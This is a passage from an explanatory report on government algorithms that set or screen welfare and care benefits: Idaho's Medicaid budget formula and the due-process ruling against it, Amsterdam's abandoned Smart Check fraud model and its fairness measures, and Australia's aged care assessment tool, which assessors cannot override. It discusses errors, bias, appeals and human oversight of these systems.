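Idaho calculated the sums with a regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit past data. It used records from 2009 and 2010 that included people's assessments and what Medicaid had paid for their care. Past spending is a proxy for need, but it is low for people who went without care they needed. The cost predictions that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

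In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula and cut the starting figure from $54,965 to $24,476, or by about 55%, according to Courthouse News Service. Individual budgets did not necessarily fall by that much, because the state also changed which answers counted and how much money each one added or subtracted. The people who sued reported cuts of up to 42%. The state's notices to them gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to a summary of an appeal ruling by Midpage (2015).

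### Four fifths of the records went unused

The state started with 3,512 records. It threw out about 1,300 because they contained obvious errors. Another 643 had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Many of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them because the others lacked essential assessment data.

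The court found that 66% of the records went unused, which is consistent with counting only the roughly 2,200 left after the state had discarded the first 1,300. Of all 3,512 records, 79% went unused.

Idaho argued that its final sample of 733 was still large enough to be statistically significant. That can be true if the missing records resemble the ones that remain, but the state's own analyst found that the region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because it had changed how it kept its records. Judge Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

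The state itself estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of people, or 360 to 540 of the 3,600. In its defence, it showed that the average person spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Money left over in most people's budgets does not help someone whose budget runs out.

Idaho knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not, and it had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the state had planned regular tests but stopped them on legal advice during the lawsuit.

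In earlier years staff could reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. As with Michigan's appeals, this was probably not the error rate for all cases, but it shows that staff often disagreed with the formula when they looked at a person's file. The state later abolished these reviews.

Arkansas's groups were so broad that people with different needs could get the same hours, even with accurate answers and correct code. Idaho's formula was finer because each answer changed the budget by its own amount, but the state had calculated those amounts from poor data. Better records would therefore have helped Idaho more than Arkansas. Some people in both states would still have had needs that the questions did not capture and would have depended on an appeal.

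### An appeal that few people could manage alone

Idaho did let a programme manager override the formula and raise a person's budget if their "health and safety" required it. But neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so the manager relied on her own judgement. The department did not tell people why she had turned them down.

People also had trouble proving that their scores were wrong. Part of the budget depended on the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, a roughly 20-page booklet in which the assessor rated how well the person could do everyday tasks. The assessor copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at particular questions and answers, but they could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher, which owned the copyright, argued that copying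 would cost it money and let people prepare their answers in advance.

An appeal took hours of gathering medical reports, finding witnesses and preparing for a hearing. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who helped people in the programme, said that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. The state did not pay coordinators specifically for time spent on appeals. There were 859 people who had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that someone appealed for a person who had nobody to do it, its manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

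A doctor or a carer who knew the person well often had the information that could correct a budget. But the state had designed a process that relied on the person to organise this information, even though it had admitted them to the programme because of a developmental disability.

### Due process as a way into the formula

The US Constitution forbids a state to take away a person's property without due process, or a fair procedure. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2015 that participants in Idaho's programme had a property interest in their benefits. To decide what procedure is fair, a court weighs the person's interest, the cost to the government, and the risk of a wrong decision, including how much another safeguard would reduce that risk.

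This gave people a way to challenge a formula that, they argued, the state was keeping secret. People can't contest a budget cut without knowing the scores and dollar amounts behind it, so a right to a fair hearing can require the state to disclose both. An early court order restored budgets to their levels before July 2011 and barred new cuts until the state had written adequate notices and released documents used in the calculation. The state later agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods, models and tools.

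On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula itself violated due process, because it was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly. He also found fault with the appeals. The state had to define "health and safety" in writing, let people use the relevant parts of the scoring booklet at hearings, and find a suitable person to help each participant before it confirmed a reduction. Winmill gave the state 90 days to submit plans for these changes. He also rejected its third attempt at a notice, because an assessor could tick a box without explaining what had changed.

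Under the ruling, Idaho could still limit its spending, but it needed a reliable method and an appeal process that people could use. Winmill did not require a perfect formula, and he refused to declare that every cut made for budgetary reasons unlawfully put people at risk of going into an institution.

Winmill ordered the state to pay more than $400,000 for the participants' legal costs from the first four years of the case, noting that their lawyers had needed to investigate the formula to win. Few people whose budgets fell by a few thousand dollars could have paid those costs themselves.

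In the settlement that followed, Idaho agreed to write a "health and safety" standard, let people copy their full scoring information, and explain budget changes more clearly, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. In 2024, eight years after the ruling and 12 years after the lawsuit began, the court appointed a special master, an outside official who works with the parties, to speed up slow progress, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

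Similar disputes continue in other states. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program listed a new lawsuit in Nebraska, where it and three other organisations are challenging an assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut Medicaid home care.

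## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a fraud model built to be fair

Unlike Idaho, which never checked how many people its formula left with too little money, Amsterdam tested its algorithm at length before using it on any live applications. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Staff measured its bias against several groups, brought in outside reviewers and consulted welfare recipients. They also measured the bias of the caseworkers it would replace, which agencies rarely do. In a live pilot the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

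Much of the public evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model but could not legally share applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

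### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the person's home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant waits longer for money. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

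The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid the discrimination of the childcare benefits scandal. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt by finding errors before the first payment. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

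### Fifteen facts about each applicant

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that calculates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers their risk score. Staff could therefore see why an application scored high, unlike the officials who checked childcare benefits. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's income, assets, housing situation, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

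The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be proxies for ethnicity. But a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input. For instance, if migrants tend to have more addresses on file than other applicants, a model that raises the score for each address will raise migrants' scores more often.

Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had treated some groups more harshly in those cases, the model could learn to do the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that staff had labelled cases "investigation-worthy" partly on subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

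Officials still made the decisions. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) describes how an employee took each flagged application through a flowchart of six questions, such as whether the applicant lived in supported housing. If the employee saw grounds for an investigation, an enforcement specialist carried it out and advised another official, who decided on the benefit. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but none did.

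The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

### Why the Participation Council objected

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council did not approve. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

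In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the consultation, records three objections. The model treated some personal characteristics, such as year of birth, as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory. The city would process a lot of personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. The city was also using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3% and called the use of an algorithm disproportionate.

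The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. This partly met the first objection, but changing the variables could not resolve the second, because the council doubted that the benefits of the search justified the intrusion. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

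A study of benefit recipients suggests that extra safeguards might not have changed their minds either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports that the prospect of a right of appeal raised recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

### What the city counted as fair

A fraud model produces a false positive when it flags someone who did nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted false positives to fall evenly on different groups, but there is more than one way to measure that.

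Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 80 did nothing wrong, and in group B, 50 did nothing wrong. The model wrongly flags 10 people in each group. One measure, the false positive share, divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group:

group A: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

group B: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

The other, the false positive rate, divides them by the people who did nothing wrong:

group A: 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%

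group B: 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

The first measure makes the model look perfectly fair. By the second, an innocent person in group B is 60% more likely to face an investigation than an innocent person in group A. The two measures are related as follows:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that did nothing wrong

If the proportion of people who did nothing wrong differs between the groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both the false positive rate and the false positive share. To bring the false positive rate to 20% in both groups, the model would have to wrongly flag 16 people in group A, and the false positive shares would then be 16% in group A and 10% in group B.

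Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered the harm of needless investigations and wanted each group as a whole to bear the same burden. They rejected a third measure, the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong), because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

Lighthouse calculated all of these measures for the first version of Smart Check:

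| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. Yet a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so an official who looked only at that share, the false discovery rate, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

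### The first test and the correction

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women.

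Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied the biases the city could measure in its current process.

To correct the model, staff reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. If a case normally counts as 1, a non-Western applicant's serious error might count as 0.8 and a Western applicant's as 1.2. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and facts that were common among non-Western applicants.

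This worked by the city's measure. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning said the city could continue "because it was fair".

The correction worsened disparities that the city's measure did not capture. According to Lighthouse, the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Innocent full-time parents had already been more likely to be flagged than other innocent applicants, and that difference also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the model's bias against men.

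Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two large groups could hide unfairness within them. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 of 100 Western applicants and 10 of 100 non-Western applicants, and half of each 100 are women. If five of the wrongly flagged Western applicants are women but all 10 of the wrongly flagged non-Western applicants are, the model wrongly flags 10% of Western women and 20% of non-Western women, even though the overall rate is 10% for both groups.

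### The live pilot

From April to August 2023, by the city's dates, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408, about one in four. If the Participation Council's estimate of 3% was right, only about 47 applications were fraudulent. Even if the model flagged all of them, about 361 of the people it flagged would have made an honest mistake or done nothing wrong.

The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged wrongly than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found the model was more likely to wrongly flag people with children.

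Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the applicants were women and about 200 of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean that roughly 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. Even if women and men were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, according to Openresearch.amsterdam.

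The accounts disagree about how well the model performed compared with caseworkers. Lighthouse found that the city investigated more people than before and was barely more likely to find a problem when it did. The city's evaluation concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse also reports that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. Both conclusions therefore rely on a comparison with how caseworkers handled earlier applications, and the mix of applicants may have changed since then.

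The model flagged too many people, probably because it had learned from cases in which more than half of the people merited investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold and flagged fewer people, but Lighthouse considered the new bias harder to explain or fix.

### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024. By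 the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's official reason for dropping the model was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. The caseworkers would not have met that standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that dropping it returned the city to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

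### Did the testing work?

There is a good case that Amsterdam's process worked. The city set conditions in advance, published a description of the model, let outsiders examine it, and ended the experiment after 1,582 applications because the results were bad. Australian officials, by contrast, expanded Robodebt even though a 2015 pilot had given them reason to doubt it.

But the tests were designed to detect unequal treatment, and a model can treat groups equally while doing a lot of harm. Smart Check would have met the city's fairness standard equally well whether it wrongly flagged 5% of every group or 50%. The city had a separate goal of reducing false positives, so it cared how many innocent people it investigated, but neither goal took into account the burden an investigation placed on them.

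Suppose Smart Check wrongly flags Irene, the hotel cleaner with lung disease, and another applicant who is healthy and has savings. The second applicant sends in bank statements and waits two weeks. Irene has to find hers while she is ill, let an investigator into her home and ask her landlord for more time to pay the rent. The city's fairness measure counts each as one false positive.

The city's public description played down this burden. The English version of the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a machine translation, calls investigations potentially "annoying". Lighthouse describes them as stressful and sometimes traumatising. The Participation Council had raised the issue of proportionality more than a year before the pilot, but the city treated its advice mainly as a reason to improve the model.

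A better measure of bias would not settle that objection. The Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, concludes in *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026) that quantitative fairness methods alone cannot prove or prevent discrimination. Amnesty International goes further in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), arguing that risk profiling in areas such as social security has systematically led to human rights violations. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, would still allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

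De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would make mistakes too, but a person it wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter.

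## Australia's aged care assessment tool: an algorithm assessors cannot overrule

Amsterdam ended its experiment and gave the work back to caseworkers, but the Australian government has given its aged care assessors less discretion. Its Integrated Assessment Tool sets how much home care an older person receives. Assessors could once adjust the tool's result. Since 1 November 2025, they have had to accept it when they recommend ongoing care at home, even if they think it is wrong for the person they interviewed.

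The tool does the same job as the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho. As in Arkansas, a trained assessor still asks the questions but no longer decides the amount.

### From an interview to a budget

Support at Home is a national programme that pays for services such as nursing and physiotherapy so that older people can stay in their homes. The government hires organisations to carry out the assessments, and in December 2024 it awarded them $1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the tool. The tool contains 11 clinically validated questionnaires and tests on matters such as memory, mobility and incontinence, and the assessor uses the ones that apply.

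One algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, places them in a more basic support programme or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help. Another assigns a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

The fullest description of the funding algorithm comes from internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The algorithm has three layers:

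- what the person can do without help
- how well the person's needs are already being met
- "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of otherwise similar people

Suppose two women need help to wash and dress. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, and the other lives alone. They have the same abilities, but the woman who lives alone has more unmet need. If she also has a condition that complicates her care, the compounding factors can raise her level above that of a neighbour who lives alone but has no such condition.

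The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out how the algorithm handles abilities and unmet needs, but omit the regression equations for the compounding factors. Idaho used the same kind of statistical formula to set budgets.

Support at Home replaced Home Care Packages, which had four levels. People who already had a package kept the same funding when they moved to the new programme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) gives the annual budgets from 1 July 2026, rounded here to the nearest dollar:

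| Level | Support at Home | Former Home Care Package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | $11,272 |
| 2 | $16,451 | $19,822 |
| 3 | $22,537 | $43,149 |
| 4 | $30,469 | $65,416 |
| 5 | $40,730 | – |
| 6 | $49,365 | – |
| 7 | $59,660 | – |
| 8 | $80,137 | – |

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned a further increase for October 2026 to cover a pay rise for nurses, according to its *Funding for Support at Home aged care nurses’ award wage increase*.

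The smallest step between levels, from level 1 to level 2, adds about $5,400 a year, and the largest, from level 7 to level 8, adds about $20,500.

People receive the budget quarterly and can carry over only $1,000 or 10% of a quarter's budget, whichever is higher. This suits steady needs better than an illness like Irene's, which has good months and bad ones. Suppose an older woman on level 3 has a quarterly budget of $5,634, and her care alternates between $3,000 in a good quarter and $8,000 in a bad one. Her care costs $22,000 a year, which is less than her annual budget. But she can keep only $1,000 of the $2,634 left after a good quarter, so she has $6,634 for the bad quarter and is $1,366 short.

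### What an assessor can still contribute

The algorithm calculates a level from the answers in the tool, and the assessor has to accept it. A written observation can therefore affect the level only if it also leads the assessor to change an answer that the algorithm uses. The department says assessors still use their clinical judgement when they choose which of the 11 instruments to use, decide how to record what they see and hear, and write a support plan with the older person.

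Suppose an assessor notices scorched pans in the kitchen of a man who insists that he cooks safely. She can give him a memory test, and a poor result may raise his level. If he does well that afternoon, she can't use the pans as grounds to move him from level 3 to level 4, but she can describe them in his support plan, which may help whoever arranges his care.

She could also be tempted to record worse answers than she believes are accurate to get the level she thinks he needs. No public evidence shows that assessors do this, but it would undermine the consistency the department wants and be harder to detect than an open override with a written reason.

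The department expected questions about people whom the standard answers might not fit. In questions and answers prepared for the launch, officials wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider culturally appropriate tests. Another question was whether the calculation would take account of "hardship or other extenuating circumstances". In the suggested reply, officials described the three layers and explained that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding. They did not identify any way for an assessor to allow for circumstances outside those layers.

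### Level 3 under the old system and the new

*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition on Change.org, describes the reassessment of the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour. The tumour affects the partner's balance and muscle strength, and physiotherapy helps them keep walking and standing upright. They had been on level 3 of the old four-level system, and the algorithm placed them on level 3 of the new eight-level one.

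At the July 2026 rates, the change in their annual budget would be:

$43,149 − $22,537 = $20,612

This is a cut of 48%, from about $830 a week to $433. The partner would have needed level 5 to keep roughly the same funding. The petitioner writes that they live on a pension of $900 a fortnight, which leaves nothing after bills to cover the gap, so the physiotherapy will have to stop.

This is one family's account, and the assessor's answers are not public. The assessor may have recorded something incorrectly, the algorithm may give too little weight to poor balance, or the old package may have been larger than the partner needed. The old system had nothing between $19,822 and $43,149, so a person who needed $25,000 of care received either too little or far too much. With eight levels, the government can match money to needs more closely, so some people's budgets would fall even if the algorithm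 worked perfectly.

But if the assessor thought the physiotherapy was essential and the new budget too small to pay for it, she could not choose a higher level. The three layers, as the department describes them, also do not include whether a person can afford care themselves. If the partner loses the ability to stand, a later assessment may lead to more funding, but only after they have suffered the harm that physiotherapy was meant to prevent.

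### The wait for funding

A higher level does not help someone still waiting for the money. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait that was acceptable under the algorithm. Other people in their nineties learned that they could face a year-long wait. Age alone does not show how urgently someone needs care, but ten months is a large part of the time a 91-year-old can expect to have left.

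The algorithm did not create the queue. The petition cites a finding by the investigative television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that an assessor had already found they needed. That financial year ended four months before assessors lost the override. In October 2025, also before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting just to be assessed, according to ANAO, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A shortage of funded places or assessors would cause delays under any method of ranking people, but the priority algorithm affects who waits longest.

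### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the department's guide still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site.

On 14 October, officials preparing for a new Aged Care Act, which would take effect on 1 November, circulated an email headed "Dot points on override". They explained that delegates decide a person's level under section 78 of the Act and must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Section 81-10 of those rules defines who qualifies for each level. The department concluded that these criteria did not allow anyone to recommend or approve a different level of ongoing home support from the one the tool produced.

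The department sent out a revised assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the Act took effect. It allows assessors to override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as the End-of-Life Pathway, which provides about $25,000 for people with three months or less to live. They may not override it to change an ongoing level, for instance from 3 to 4. According to the petition, other emails released under freedom of information show that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to overrule the algorithm.

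Officials planned to telephone the assessment organisations that day and tell them that the manual now "clarified" when they could override the tool. But they had also prepared for a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor and update it.

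The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason when they change a level. The department planned to check regularly for overrides that broke the new guidance and raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be supportive while people adjusted.

The law stops aged care assessors from entering a different level, although the software would let them. In the penalty system for job seekers, the software prevented discretion that the law allowed. The department withheld parts of the October emails as legal advice, so outsiders cannot read the reasoning behind the ban. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. However, the Act leaves the criteria to the rules, so the government could have written rules that let assessors use their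 judgement.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The tool came from a February 2021 recommendation by a separate royal commission, on aged care, to replace the existing assessment processes with a single one. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the tool and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

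The reviewers thought the data could be a rich source, but they had not examined the model the department was building. They were mainly considering a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding, and they advised running such a system for a period before it affected funding. They noted that the department might keep a human decision-maker and treated this as important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

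The reviewers also found that fewer than 3% of the people in the trial, or about 660, completed each of the questionnaires on urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. They thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for them, but a model built on the trial still had relatively few examples from which to learn how much extra help these problems require. Assessors also made very little use of the memory tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The department now relies on culturally appropriate tests of this kind for First Nations people instead of an override.

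The department later revised the algorithm using over 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. This partly provided the trial period that Taylor Fry had recommended, because assessors could still adjust results then. But according to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing established that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, and that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

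These accounts are compatible. The 2023 trial tested the questions and gathered data, but it did not test whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level when nobody can correct it. To test that, the department could have had experienced clinicians choose levels for a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's answers, then compared their choices with the algorithm's.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* gives reasons to expect some disagreement. Experts reviewed assessment answers and estimated how much support each person needed, but experts can differ even when they use well-developed tools. The article found no studies of how well such assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them. It also warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and so underestimate needs related to memory,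 safety and complex care.

The 11 instruments have error rates too, and using several of them increases the chance of a mistake. Suppose each gives the right score 95% of the time and the errors are independent. An assessor who uses four of them has a 19% chance of at least one wrong score:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

With all 11, the chance would be 43%. Many of these errors would be too small to change the person's level, so the figures don't estimate how often people get the wrong budget. But they show that validating each instrument separately is not enough to validate the level the algorithm calculates from all of them.

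### The case for consistency

The department argues for consistency, as supporters of the Arkansas formula did. This is a reasonable argument in a national programme, where assessors work for many organisations and a person's funding could otherwise depend on who visited or how well a relative argued.

Money for aged care is also limited. Moving 100 people from level 3 to level 4 would cost about $793,000 a year, enough to fund another 35 people at level 3. An assessor considering an override meets the person who would gain from it, but not the people who may wait longer as a result.

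But an algorithm can treat people consistently only in the respects it measures. If it underestimates the needs of everyone with a particular condition, they will all receive too little. The department could have limited inconsistency without banning overrides. The software already prompts assessors for a reason when they override it, and the department had planned to monitor how they used overrides. It could have required a second clinician to approve each change, or investigated organisations that raised people's levels unusually often.

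Overrides would also have helped the department improve the algorithm. If assessors kept raising the levels of people with brain tumours, for example, the designers would have reason to check how the algorithm handles them. The department has promised to monitor the results and listen to feedback, but it no longer has a record of the level each assessor would have chosen.

### Complaints and reviews

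An older person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. If the assessor made a mistake, a delegate can ask for a correction. The original guidance allowed this within 42 days of the decision. In June 2026, the government changed the procedure for correcting mistakes. HelloCare considered the change inadequate because families, clinicians and some of the tool's designers had objected to results that involved no mistake by the assessor.

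Aged Care Guide published figures on review requests while a bill to restore the override was before the Senate in 2026:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. As with Michigan's appeals, this is not the error rate for all cases. The small number of requests doesn't show that most levels are right either, because many of the people affected are very old or ill, and some may not know that the level could be wrong. The 215 withdrawals, the largest group, are hard to interpret without the reasons. Some people may have had their level corrected another way, while others may have given up or died.

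A review is also a weaker safeguard than an override, because it comes after the decision and the older person or their supporter has to request it in writing. If the same rules bind the reviewer, as the department's reading suggests, the reviewer can correct a wrong answer but cannot raise a level that follows from accurate answers. People appealing in Arkansas had the same difficulty.

Assessors, families and advocacy organisations had raised hundreds of complaints and concerns by April 2026, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). MND Australia represents people with motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles. Its chief executive, Clare Sullivan, worried that an inquiry into complaints would miss the central issue, the algorithm itself.

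On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", a reference to Robodebt (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, also compared the system to Robodebt because assessors cannot override the algorithm's result. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

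Robodebt and the aged care tool both removed a human check. But Robodebt's averaging contradicted the law, whereas assessors who accept the level the tool assigns are following the law. A person who receives too little care may therefore have no unlawful decision to challenge.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the national human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and said human oversight, transparency and review were essential.

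The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to a level. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on transparency and review and the other on independent auditing of automated decisions.

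The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, on 19 October 2025, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official acknowledged in the same email that the rules did not include the equations for the compounding factors. The official was right that a person with the full formula could follow the calculation, but older people and their families did not have it.

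On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a person's result from it. If they can, a family could check whether the algorithm had calculated a level correctly from the assessor's answers. The family would still need other evidence to show whether the level was enough for the person to live safely at home.

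The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so its error rate is unknown. The Ombudsman's case for an override does not depend on that rate, since even a very accurate algorithm will sometimes be wrong, and an assessor who notices a mistake should be able to correct it. But the department would need to know the error rate to judge whether an override is enough. Assessors could correct mistakes one at a time if 1% of levels were wrong, but if 30% were, the department would need a different algorithm.

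The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### Attempts to restore the override

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, had already introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Senate passed it, but the government blocked it in the House of Representatives, according to the petition.

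A Senate committee has been investigating Support at Home since November 2025. Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* lists the inquiry's subjects, including help for people in financial difficulty, the effect on hospitals, and people moving from the old packages. In *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*, the Inspector-General of Aged Care told the committee that flaws in the programme's design undermined its purpose, and made 19 recommendations.

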